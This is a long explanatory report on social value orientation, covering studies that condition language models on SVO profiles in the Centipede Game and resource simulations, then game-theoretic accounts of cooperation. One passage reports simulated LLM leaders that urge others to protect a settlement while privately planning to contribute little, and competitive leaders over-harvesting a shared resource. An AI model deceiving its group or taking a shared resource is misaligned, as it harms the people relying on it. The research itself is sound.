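Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tried both on the same eight models. These were four GPT models from OpenAI (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano), two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 4. They switched off reasoning, so the models answered without first writing out intermediate steps. This let the researchers read the probability of each possible answer directly.

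### The Centipede Game

The models played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass. A pot of points starts at 40 and grows by 40 at each step. A player who takes ends the game and gets three-quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the remaining quarter. A player who passes leaves the next decision to the other player.

| Step | Who decides | A and B get, if the decider takes | Weight needed to pass |
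|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 0.20 (11.3°) |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 | 0.43 (23.2°) |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 0.56 (29.1°) |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 | 0.64 (32.5°) |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | 0.69 (34.7°) |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 | depends on the ending |

The game has two versions. If B passes at step 6, both players get nothing in the zero-end version and 140 each in the fair-end version.

A selfish B takes at step 6 in either version, because 180 is more than 0 or 140. A selfish A who foresees this takes at step 5, because 150 is more than 60. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so A takes 30 at step 1 and leaves B with 10, although both would have had more if the game had ended at step 4.

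The last column applies the formula own + w × other to a player who expects the other to take at the next step. If A passes at step 1, A loses 10 points and B gains 50, so A passes if w is above 0.2. The threshold then rises because the player who passes loses more for each point the other gains. At step 6 of the fair-end game, it falls to 0.5 (26.6°) because B loses 40 points by passing and A gains 80. In the zero-end game, passing at step 6 hurts both players, so anyone with a positive w takes.

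Concern for the other player can therefore keep the game going, but how far depends on the ending. Two players at 30° who knew each other's weights would stop at step 4 of the zero-end game, but in the fair-end game they would keep passing until they reached the equal split.

### How people played

The human data come from Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*. They recruited 164 people for the zero-end game and 162 for the fair-end game. Participants completed the Slider, then played their game twice, each time with a different partner. Both tasks offered a chance of real payment.

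Zero-end games most often ended at step 2 or 3. Fair-end games tended to end either very early or at the equal split, and they were about 24 percentage points more likely than zero-end games to reach the last outcome.

Prosocial people kept the game going slightly longer. Games ended at step 2.92 on average for pairs with no prosocial player and step 3.43 for pairs with two, counting the last outcome as step 7. People who passed at least once scored only about 4° higher on the Slider than those who took at their first opportunity in the zero-end game, and about 3° higher in the fair-end game. Everyone completed the Slider before playing, so answering it may have influenced how they played.

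### How the models played by default

Without an induced orientation, the models differed greatly. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen model took at almost every step. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game and mostly passed in the first half of the zero-end game. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months after GPT-5.1, always took from step 3 onwards. Results from 2023 and 2024 models are therefore more useful as history than as a guide to current models.

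Each model played the two games in much the same way, whereas people responded strongly to the different endings. The models were also more predictable than people, often choosing the same action with near certainty.

### Giving models the Slider

Saponara and colleagues then gave the models the Slider, one item at a time, and calculated an average score from the probabilities of the models' answers. They used two kinds of prompt. In one, they told the model it was a participant and should choose what it most preferred. In the other, they told it that it was an expert predicting what a participant would prefer.

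Scores were higher on average with the expert prompt. Most models changed only slightly, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their usual order. This doesn't necessarily mean that its preferences changed, because a selfish person could also predict that most people would share.

Changing the order of the options is a stricter test because it leaves the question and the payoffs the same. Reversing the nine options in each item lowered scores on average. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower, but GPT-5.4 scored higher.

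A habit of choosing options near the start of a list could explain the average fall. Someone who picked the first option in every item would score 30.5° (prosocial) in the usual order and 14.7° (individualistic) in the reversed order. They would get both scores without considering the payoffs or the other person.

The models' average scores all lay between 8° and 37°, and scores in this range are among the most common in the human sample. A model that chose options only by their position in the list would also score in this range, so the averages alone don't show that the models have humanlike preferences.

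The researchers found no relationship between a model's elicited score and how it played by default. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to be above about .7 to be distinguishable from chance. In people, the correlation between orientation and cooperation is about .2 to .3, and the study could easily have missed a relationship of that size. The order effect is better evidence that these scores don't measure a stable preference.

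### Telling a model which orientation to adopt

To induce an orientation, the researchers used the answers of real participants. In the version where the model plays a participant, the prompt has four parts:

- the nine options in each of the six Slider items, with the one "you" chose
- a statement that these choices reflect the model's preferences and that "you must act accordingly during other tasks"
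- the resulting Slider score
- the name of the type that goes with the score

The rules of the Centipede Game follow. The researchers repeated this with each of the 56 different sets of answers in the human data, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the sets more people had chosen.

The error is the average gap, over the six steps, between a model's probability of taking and the human figure. An error of 0.32, for example, means the two differ by 32 percentage points on average.

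| | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Average error by default | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with induced orientations | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction | 25% | 36% |
| Models closer to people than a coin-flipping agent | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

(The reductions are averages of each model's own percentage, so they don't exactly match the change in the average errors.)

The lowest errors, about 0.1, came from the larger Qwen model in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game. Only these two models did better than a coin flip in the zero-end game.

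The coin-flipping agent takes with 50% probability at every step. It does well in the zero-end game because people's probability of taking starts low and rises by about 12 percentage points per step, so 50% is never extremely far off. A model that is nearly certain to take or pass can be much further from the human figure. The agent represents nothing about people, so a model that does worse isn't yet a useful substitute for human participants in this game.

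The coin is easier to beat in the fair-end game. People took at each step about 20% of the time, so the coin's error is about 0.3. But an agent that always passed would have an error of about 0.2, lower than the 0.28 that the models averaged with induced orientations.

### Did the models match the right people to the right choices?

A model can match the overall human results while getting the effect of orientation on behaviour wrong. Suppose that at some step half of the people, all individualists, take, and the other half, all prosocials, pass. A model that took when given an individualist's profile and passed when given a prosocial one would match the overall rate of taking exactly. A model that did the reverse would match it too, because half of its profiles would still lead it to take.

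Even profiles that affected choices at random could reduce the error, because they would make an overly predictable model's choices more varied. The researchers therefore also checked whether models with higher induced scores were less likely to take. They were, at every step except the last one of the zero-end game, so the profiles did more than add noise. At step 3 of the fair-end game, for example, the fitted curve gives about a 70% chance of taking for a score of 8° and 35% for a score of 37°.

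Models may act out a profile more strongly than the people who supplied it. Averaged over both games, the fitted curves predict that two model players with induced scores of 37° would end the game about one step later than two at 8°. Among people, pairs with two prosocial players ended about half a step later than pairs with none. The comparison is rough because the curves combine all eight models and the human groups cover a range of scores.

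The analysis of the models compares totals across the sample, which can't show whether the model predicts individuals' choices correctly. A better test would compare each person's choices with those the model makes when given that person's Slider answers. The human experiment recorded both people's choices and their Slider answers.

### Why steering can work without a stable preference

The formula own + w × other represents a particular social value orientation only once w has a value. A language model could work similarly, with the prompt supplying the preference and the model connecting that preference to a choice.

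The model could have learned this connection in training. Stories, biographies and psychology papers contain many descriptions of generous and selfish people, often followed by what those people did. A model that has learned these patterns can continue a description of a generous person with a generous choice. It can do this without favouring generosity when the description is missing, so the Slider could give unstable scores even if steering works.

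But the prompt's wording alone might produce much of the effect. A model told that it is prosocial and must act accordingly could pass more often because it associates the word "prosocial" with cooperation, even if it ignored the six answers and the exact score.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results give some reason to suspect this. It was one of the two models closest to people, but it usually failed the comprehension test from the human experiment. It nearly always gave the wrong answer when asked what B receives if B passes at step 2 and A then takes (the answer is 30). The model may still have used the payoffs when it chose, but a model can evidently match people well without reliably answering questions about what the choices lead to.

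On the other hand, models with prosocial profiles were slightly more likely to take at step 6 of the zero-end game, where passing would leave both players with nothing. If the models had simply associated "prosocial" with passing, they would have been less likely to take. At least some of them therefore seem to have accounted for the consequences, although the effect was small and the consequences at that step are unusually obvious.

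Changing the prompt could separate these explanations. The researchers could give a model the six answers without the score or type, or the type without the answers. They could also pair prosocial answers with an individualistic label to see which has more influence. If the label mostly determines the model's behavior, the model should behave the same way for two people with different scores but the same type. A single smooth curve through all the scores can't show whether this happens.

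Which part of the prompt works may not matter to someone who only needs varied characters in a simulation. It matters more to a researcher who wants to use SVO scores to predict how particular people will behave, because a one-word label leaves out most of what the test measured.

### Agents on Mars

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) gave SVO angles to simulated players in a game called Port of Mars. Saponara and colleagues later wrote that nobody had yet used SVO to condition language models in strategic interactions, but the earlier study had done so. Their contribution was to use Slider answers from people who had also played the game, so they could compare the results with human choices.

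In Port of Mars, five players run a settlement whose shared infrastructure starts with 100 health points and loses 25 each round. Each player has ten blocks of time per round to spend on repairs, which restore one health point per block, or on personal goals, which earn points. The players must therefore spend an average of five blocks each on repairs to keep health steady. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

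Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five roles, with angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The settlement survived in 81% of games. The player at −15° spent about 3 blocks per round on repairs and averaged 10 points, while the player at 60° spent about 7 and averaged 4. Without group discussions, players spent less on repairs, and the survival rate fell to 71%.

These prompts raise the same question about wording. They define the angle by how much someone values the two outcomes but sort it into types with the Slider's cut-offs, which mixes two scales. The prompt for group discussions also names the types, so the model could treat −15° as a synonym for "competitive". In a separate experiment without SVO, Slumbers and colleagues described players with words such as "selfish" and "Machiavellian" or "altruistic" and "generous". Players described as selfish spent 8.3 blocks on repairs and those described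 as cooperative spent 40.8, so ordinary adjectives can also produce large differences.

The researchers had no SVO scores from human players, but they had data on four cultural groups, defined by people's attitudes to social order and individual achievement. Average spending on repairs ranged only from 47.5 to 52.5 across the human groups, but from 13 to 34 across simulated players given descriptions of the same groups. As in the Centipede Game, the descriptions seem to have made the simulated players differ from each other more than the real people did.

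### Does a prosocial leader help?

When Slumbers and colleagues made one player the leader, settlements survived less often if the leader had a higher social value orientation angle. A leader at −15° might urge everyone to protect the settlement while privately planning to spend very little on it, whereas a leader at 60° was already contributing a lot and had less room to improve the outcome.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a simulation where eight agents harvest a shared resource. Only the leaders were given orientations, and the other agents were neutral. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups with a competitive leader survived for an average of 1.1 of the six rounds, compared with 5.8 for groups with a prosocial leader. Competitive leaders harvested 34.7 units per round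 and prosocial leaders harvested 4.9, when an equal sustainable share was about 6.25.

The leader's role probably explains much of the difference. In Port of Mars, the other players had their own orientations, and some contributed generously whatever the leader did. In the harvesting simulation, the leader wrote the policy that guided everyone. A selfish leader can benefit a group by persuading others to contribute, but can ruin it by setting a bad policy or taking most of the resource. The same induced orientation can help or harm a group, depending on what the agent has the power to do.

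### What SocialEval measures

For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 153 branching stories in which a character pursues a goal. They classified the stories rather than the models, labelling each story prosocial, proself or antisocial according to how the goal affects the character and others. The model chooses what the character says at each branch, and succeeds if the character achieves the goal. The table gives success rates for the English versions.

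| Stories | Average person | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (106) | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Proself (27) | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Antisocial (20) | 50.0% | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest overall score of the models in Chen and colleagues' table. It trailed people most in the antisocial stories, and it also trailed them by about 23 percentage points in the Chinese versions of the proself stories. Models tended to choose friendly or constructive remarks even when doing so made them miss the goal, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that models are prosocial.

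Choosing the friendly remark is prosocial in the behavioural sense, but a model might choose it because its developers trained it to be polite, because it misjudged which remark would work, or because it has a preference about the other character's outcome. Giving the same models the Slider could help compare these explanations, but only if their scores stayed the same when the options were reordered.

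A strong habit of being friendly could also make it harder to induce a competitive orientation. But in the harvesting simulation, GPT-4o took far more than its share when told to be competitive. Writing a large number may be easier for a model than manipulating somebody in a conversation.

### Reasoning models and agents with tools

It is still largely unknown whether these results apply to models that reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in the harvesting simulation, can do so, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Researchers are still using the Slider to elicit orientations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among fifteen tests of how models choose.

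Studies of related tasks suggest that reasoning could affect how models respond to prompts and steering. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that models judged fewer allocations "fair" than "acceptable", but that the choice of word affected advanced reasoning models less. Their scores on the Slider might also depend less on the prompt, but these models could still respond strongly to other kinds of steering. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models with reasoning switched on gave more in the dictator game when researchers induced sadness, while models without it responded less consistently.

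In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small reasoning models play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The models tended to pursue short-term gains rather than lasting cooperation. But when the researchers reminded them to maximise their total payoff over all the rounds, without asking them to care about the partner, several became more willing to cooperate with partners who cooperated. A low rate of cooperation can therefore come from failing to plan ahead, so it would be a mistake to infer a model's social value orientation from it, just as it would be to infer a person's from their move in a repeated game.

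Results are harder to find for tool-using agents, which are language models that can operate software such as calendars or payment systems. No 2026 study appears to have tested their social value orientation. The Slider may not be enough to test them, because it identifies the other person and states exactly what that person gets from each choice. An agent that reschedules a meeting has to work out who will be affected and how much they will mind. It might divide points generously on the Slider and still cause a lot of inconvenience because nobody told it how its choices would affect other people.

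## What cooperation needs besides caring about outcomes

Two people who care about each other can still do badly together when the effect of each person's choice depends on what the other does.

### Two hunters

The stag hunt comes from an example by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters separately choose to hunt either a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

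| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates. The risk is that you hunt stag and your partner doesn't. If p is the probability that the other hunter hunts stag, a selfish hunter gets 4p on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hunting stag is better for them only if p is above 75%.

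Now suppose that both hunters have a weight angle of 45° and so want the largest total. If one hunts stag, the total is 8 if the other hunts stag too and 3 if the other hunts hare. If both hunt hare, the total is 6. Neither hunter can raise the total by switching alone when both hunt stag or when both hunt hare, so both outcomes are equilibria, as they are for selfish hunters. Both hunters prefer 8 to 6, but each has a reason to hunt stag only if they think the other is likely enough to do so.

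Concern for the other makes a hunter more willing to choose stag. A hunter who weighs the other's payoff by w chooses stag if p is above 3/(4 + 4w), which is 50% at 26.6° and 37.5% at 45°. A hunter at 45° will therefore choose stag with some partners whom a selfish hunter wouldn't trust, but two such hunters will still both choose hare if they are pessimistic enough about each other. A dislike of inequality doesn't remove this possibility, because the hunters get equal payoffs in both equilibria.

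### "After you"

The hunters in the stag hunt agree on which outcome is best, but two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge may not. Suppose the one who goes first gets 3 and the one who yields gets 1. If both yield, they wait and get 0 each, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each.

A driver who wants the largest total has no reason to prefer either order, since both give 4. Altruists have the opposite problem from selfish drivers, because each wants the other to go first. An altruist who expects the other to go will wait, so if both expect this, both wait. Neither knows that the other is waiting. An altruist who did know would go, because the other would then get 1 instead of 0.

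We can work out how often this happens if the drivers are alike, can't communicate and have nothing to tell them apart. Each then goes with the same probability q. Going and yielding must be equally good at that q, because otherwise both drivers would always choose the better option. For a selfish driver, going is worth 3 − 13q on average and yielding is worth q, so q is 3/14. The table gives the results for three kinds of pair.

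| Both drivers are | Each goes | Both wait | One goes | Crash | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (0°) | 21.4% | 61.7% | 33.7% | 4.6% | 0.43 |
| Sum-maximisers (45°) | 14.3% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2.0% | 0.57 |
| Altruists (90°) | 7.1% | 86.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 0.43 |

The altruists crash much less often than the selfish drivers, but they waste so much time waiting that their average total is the same. All three pairs do badly compared with the available total of 4.

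A convention solves the problem. If both drivers know that the car going uphill has priority, together they get the full 4 every time, whatever their orientations. Even selfish drivers will follow it, because yielding to someone who is about to go earns 1 instead of −10, and going when the other yields earns 3 instead of 0. But the convention has to be shared, and a driver who has learned the opposite rule is more dangerous than one who has learned none, because they will go without hesitating.

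### Talking and committing

Communication can help people coordinate, as when drivers without a convention wave each other through or hunters agree on a plan before they set out, but it doesn't always help. *Team reasoning* (2017), Colman and Gold's review of how people coordinate, discusses a version of the stag hunt by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8.

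A selfish hunter who plans to hunt hare now gains a point if the other hunts stag. They would promise to hunt stag whatever they intended, so the other learns nothing from the promise. Aumann used this kind of argument to persuade the Nobel laureate John Harsanyi that even talking beforehand would not secure the better outcome unless the players could make enforceable agreements.

Concern for the partner can make the promise believable. A hunter who plans to hunt hare values the outcome at 8 + 0 × w if they deceive their partner and at 7 + 7w if they are honest. They therefore have no reason to lie if w is above 1/7, an angle of only 8.1°. Two mildly prosocial hunters still need to talk, but they can believe each other if each knows that the other is mildly prosocial.

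Commitment can replace trust. If one hunter visibly sets off after the stag and can't turn back, even a selfish partner will follow to get 4 instead of 3 (or 9 instead of 8 in Aumann's version). In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner would respond to the same commitment by defecting, to get 5 instead of 3. The players there need a commitment that punishes defection, such as a deposit of 3 points that a defector forfeits. Defecting then earns 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0.

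### Cooperating without concern

Repetition can have the same effect as the deposit. Suppose that two selfish players repeat the 5-3-1-0 game with no known last round, and that each round counts for d times as much as the one before. This might be because they prefer to have their points sooner, or because there is only a probability of d that another round takes place. Both plan to cooperate until one of them defects, and then to defect in every later round.

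Defecting today gains 2 points, because the player gets 5 instead of 3. From the next round on, it loses 2 points per round, because the player gets 1 instead of 3. At today's value, those losses add up to

2 × (d + d² + d³ + …) = 2d / (1 − d)

This is at least 2 if d is at least 1/2. Selfish players can therefore keep cooperating if each round counts for at least half as much as the previous one. Cooperation requires more patience when the partner is more forgiving. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then return to cooperating, gaining 2 now and losing 3 in the next round, so cooperating is the best reply only if d is at least 2/3.

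Selfish players still need to think the other player is likely enough to cooperate, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. With d at 3/4, a player who follows the cooperative plan gets a total of 12 against someone who also follows it and 3 against a permanent defector. A permanent defector gets 8 against someone who follows the plan and 4 against another permanent defector. These payoffs form a stag hunt, in which the cooperative plan is better if the chance that the other player has adopted it is above 20%. The plan fails if the players know which round is the last, because they will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

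Concern for the partner can reduce the patience needed for cooperation. The minimum d is (2 − 3w)/(4 − w), which falls from 0.5 to about 0.37 when w rises from 0 to 0.2. But a player with a w above 0.25 would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, so their partner may doubt that they would carry out the threat to retaliate that had sustained cooperation.

So cooperation doesn't require concern for the other's payoff, which fits the experiment in which individualists cooperated with tit-for-tat partners. But people also cooperate in single rounds with strangers, where neither patience nor a threat can explain it. They may do so because they give weight to the stranger's outcome. Researchers have also proposed that people respond to intentions, follow rules or think as members of a team.

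### Kind acts and forced ones

If your weight on other people's payoffs is fixed, you should treat someone who does you a favour by choice the same as someone who does the same favour because they have no alternative. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) presents a model in which you treat them differently.

In his prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0, while each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. To measure a player's kindness, he takes what they give the other player, subtracts a fair amount, and divides the difference by the full range of what they could have given. The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least they could have given, leaving out choices that are wasteful for both players. In this game, cooperating has a kindness of +1/2 and defecting −1/2. A player who is forced to cooperate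 has a kindness of 0 because they had no other choice.

Each player then maximises

U = own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

where the other's kindness is what the player believes it to be. Let each point be worth X. Against a willing cooperator, cooperating gives 4X + 0.75 and defecting gives 6X + 0.25, so the player cooperates if X is below 0.25. Against a defector, cooperating gives −0.75 and defecting gives X − 0.25, so the player defects at any stakes. Against a forced cooperator, only the points count, and the player defects to get 6X instead of 4X.

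When the stakes are small, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are thus both equilibria. Rabin argues that a fixed concern for others could not produce both. Cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 points so that the other gains 4, while cooperating with a defector means giving up only 1 so that the other gains 5, so anyone with a fixed concern who would do the first would also do the second. He is right about this game, but with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, two players with fixed weight angles of 30° have both equilibria. The forced cooperator is therefore a better test of whether intentions matter than conditional cooperation.

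Rabin also shows that no change to the payoffs could reproduce his model. A couple want to spend the evening together, but the man prefers opera and the woman prefers boxing. If she goes to the boxing because she expects him there, she is being neither kind nor unkind, and he would rather join her. If she goes to the boxing although she expects him at the opera, she is giving up her own evening to spoil his. If the stakes are small enough, he would then rather go to the opera out of spite. Her action and the material payoffs are the same in both cases, but his preference reverses because of what he thinks she expected. A payoff table gives him one fixed number for each outcome, so it can't represent both preferences.

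Rabin's model fits Ackermann and colleagues' finding that people gave less to somebody who had made a mean choice. Rabin cites earlier experiments in which people judged others by their motives, but he admits that the effect was less extreme than in his model. He adds that he left ordinary altruism out of the model, and that this is the only reason his players completely ignore the loss of someone forced to cooperate.

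A defender of outcome weights could let w rise for kind partners and fall for unkind ones. Rabin's formula is itself a utility function. He mentions a reply by another economist, Van Kolpin, that ordinary game theory can handle such games if players' beliefs count as part of their strategies. But Rabin's utility depends on what the other person expected and could have done instead. The Slider measures neither, so we can't use its score to predict how the respondent's w would change.

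### Following a rule that helps nobody

People sometimes wait at a red light at night with no other car in sight. Nobody else's payoff is at stake, so the weight they put on others' outcomes can't explain why they wait. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) based an experiment on this situation in *Norms Make Preferences Social*.

Participants started with €8 and walked a stick figure past five red traffic lights, losing 8 cents for every second they took. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on at any time. Waiting at all five lights cost them about €2 and benefited no other participant. The only reason the instructions gave for waiting was "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." With that sentence included, 62.5% waited at least 25 seconds in total. When the instructions left it out, only 12.5% did.

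The researchers then had people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In some sessions, they secretly grouped people by how long they had waited, from longest to shortest. In others, they formed groups at random. The table shows what share of their endowment people contributed.

| Groups | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Longest waiters together | 58% | 64% |
| Shortest waiters together | 58% | 29% |
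| Random, traffic lights before the game | 60% | 43% |
| Random, traffic lights after the game | 60% | 41% |

In the random groups, waiting times at the lights didn't predict how much somebody contributed, which suggests that people who wait aren't simply more generous. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that rule-followers follow a norm of contributing as long as others do. When grouped together, they keep each other contributing, but in a mixed group the same norm allows them to stop when others do.

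The difference between the sorted groups is large, but there were only nine groups of each kind. The direct evidence that rule-followers respond more to others' contributions is weaker (p = 0.078). In other games, rule-followers returned more of the money a partner had entrusted to them. They also gave somewhat more in the dictator game, where the correlation between giving and waiting time was .19.

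Participants may have waited just to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this description but argue that caring about what an experimenter wants is itself a form of sensitivity to norms. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how the same people behave when nobody in authority has stated a rule. *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) reports that a more abstract task without traffic lights produced similar choices in five countries.

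Norms can also explain behaviour that varies with the setting. In one such model, a person's utility is their own payoff minus a penalty for departing from the norm. Suppose the norm is to split $10 equally, and the penalty for a dictator is one-fifth of the square of whatever they keep above $5. They will keep $7.50 and give $2.50, an in-between gift that fixed linear weights can't produce. If the dictator has earned the right to divide the money, the norm may be to keep all of it, and the same person will give nothing. In experiments, giving does depend on how people become dictators, and on small changes to the options.

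This model is a utility function, so in that sense richer utility functions already account for rule-following too. But the added term measures how far an action is from a rule, not what anyone receives. The model also risks explaining everything, since we could invent a norm to fit any choice. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov guarded against this by asking 205 other people to rate how socially appropriate various actions were and paying them for matching the most common rating. The ratings mostly agreed with the norms the researchers had inferred from the games.

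The Slider may partly measure respect for rules, because a respondent may share points out of respect for a norm of sharing. That could help the score predict behaviour wherever the same norm applies. But that part of the score wouldn't reflect a preference over outcomes, and it might not predict behaviour where the norm is different. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's participants didn't take a test of social value orientation, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the two measures overlap.

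### "What should we do?"

The Hi-Lo game is the simplest case that outcome weights don't explain. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and nothing if their choices differ. According to Colman and Gold, almost everyone chooses High, yet in standard game theory a player has a reason to choose High only if they expect the other player to choose it too.

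Social value orientation doesn't help here. The two payoffs are always equal, so own + w × other is (1 + w) × own. For any w above −1, this multiplies every payoff by the same positive number and leaves the players with the same problem.

Colman and Gold call it a fallacy to argue that a player who knows nothing about the other should assume the other is equally likely to choose High or Low, and should therefore choose High. On that assumption, High is worth 1 on average and Low is worth 0.5. But if the argument were sound, the other player would follow it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Their objection applies to perfectly rational players who know that they both are, but ordinary people may not think that far ahead.

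The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a different solution, called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" They look for the outcome that is best for the pair and, if there is only one, do their part in it. This means choosing High in Hi-Lo, and cooperating in the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma if the pair's aim is the largest total.

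The two theories differ on what to do about a partner who may not think this way. Bacharach's team reasoners maximise the group's expected payoff, given the probability that others identify with the group. If the group's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, they will cooperate even with a partner who is certain to defect, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. Sugden's team reasoners cooperate only if they have some assurance that the other will too, and never knowingly accept a loss for the sake of the team.

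In Bacharach's theory, players who reason as a team don't always hunt stag. Suppose that each hunter in the 4-3-0 stag hunt thinks as a team member with probability v and otherwise hunts hare. If team members hunt stag, the hunters' average combined payoff is 8v² − 6v + 6. They would get 6 if both always hunted hare, so hunting stag is better for the team only if v is above 75%. Team reasoning therefore removes the circularity of "I will if you will", but players still need an expectation about how the other thinks.

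The experimental evidence for team reasoning is mixed. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, gave people five games in which one outcome was better for both players than the only Nash equilibrium. In each game, most people chose the strategy that led towards the better outcome. This counts against pure self-interest, but people who wanted a high joint payoff might have made the same choices without thinking as a team. Colman and Gold describe two experiments by Bardsley and colleagues that tested team reasoning against the idea that people think only a step or two ahead. One experiment favoured team reasoning and the other favoured the rival idea.

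Team reasoning also fails to settle which driver should go first at the narrow bridge. The total is 4 whichever driver goes first, so "What should we do?" has two equally good answers. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) allows team reasoners to coordinate by following existing practices, so the drivers still need a convention.

Of the three accounts, team reasoning is the hardest to turn into a preference, because it changes how people get from preferences to choices. We could write a utility function that assigns 1 to the outcome where both players choose High and 0 to every other outcome. High would then never be worse than Low. But we could equally well write a function that makes people choose Low, so the function only restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. And if the original payoffs already included everything the players cared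 about, we would have no grounds for changing them.

Social value orientation can explain why prosocial people cooperate in some social dilemmas, although Colman and Gold claim it can't. In the 5-3-1-0 game, a player at 45°, who weighs both players' payoffs equally, prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, and so doesn't need to predict the other's choice. Colman and Gold's criticism is right for the stag hunt and Hi-Lo, where even players who want the largest total must first guess what the other will do.

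### One ingredient among several

The fairest defence of social value orientation is that it was never meant to be a complete theory of cooperation. Bogaert and colleagues' review also used expectations, trust and incentives to explain cooperation. A measure of how much people care about others can be valid even if caring is sometimes not enough to make them cooperate.

The examples above support this defence. A higher w lowers the confidence a hunter needs, makes promises more believable and can reduce the patience needed in a repeated game. Its effect depends on what else is present, which may be one reason its average correlation with cooperation is modest.

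The defence doesn't apply to researchers and engineers who treat the angle as a measure of how cooperative somebody is. Two autonomous cars at 45° would need a rule about who goes first as much as two selfish ones would. It is also hard to separate concern for others' outcomes from other causes of cooperation. When Messick and McClintock wanted to change people's orientations in 1968, one method was to call the other player a "partner" or an "opponent". The word "partner" might make people value the other player's points more, but it might also suggest a norm of helping or lead them to think as a team.

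### Good partners and bad neighbours

This report has so far treated cooperation as a success, but in many games people who aren't playing also have a stake. The game in which A and B take a and b units from a shared stock, each worth 12 − a − b, can also describe two bakers. They bake a and b loaves at no cost, and the price of a loaf falls as they bake more. The buyers' gain is what the loaves are worth to them minus what they pay.

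| Angle of both bakers | Price | Profit of each | Buyers' gain | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 26.6° | 5.1 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| 45° | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

(The last row assumes that the bakers share production equally.)

The more the bakers care about each other, the less they bake and the more they charge. At 45° they behave like a cartel. Each could honestly claim to be acting prosocially towards the other, but the buyers lose 14 while the bakers gain 4 between them. If the bakers gave the buyers' gain the same weight as their own profits, they would bake 12 loaves and give them away, for a total gain of 72.

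The other routes to cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Selfish bakers who are patient enough can keep prices high by threatening a price war. A rule-follower may respect a trade's custom of not undercutting colleagues. Bacharach suggested that identifying with a group could explain suicide bombers. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that it can be rational for people who identify with a group to play their part in the outcome that is best for it. Their argument does not settle whether the group's aims are good for anyone else.

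Designers of artificial agents also have to decide whose rewards the agents should weigh. In Toghi and colleagues' simulation, human drivers on the ramp usually failed to merge when the autonomous cars gave weight only to one another's rewards.

A standard test of social value orientation can't detect this because it involves only the respondent and one other person. A decomposed game with a third person could detect it, for example by having respondents choose either 85 points each for themselves and a partner but nothing for the third person, or 70 points each for all three. Someone who chose the first option could still have a perfectly prosocial score on the Slider.
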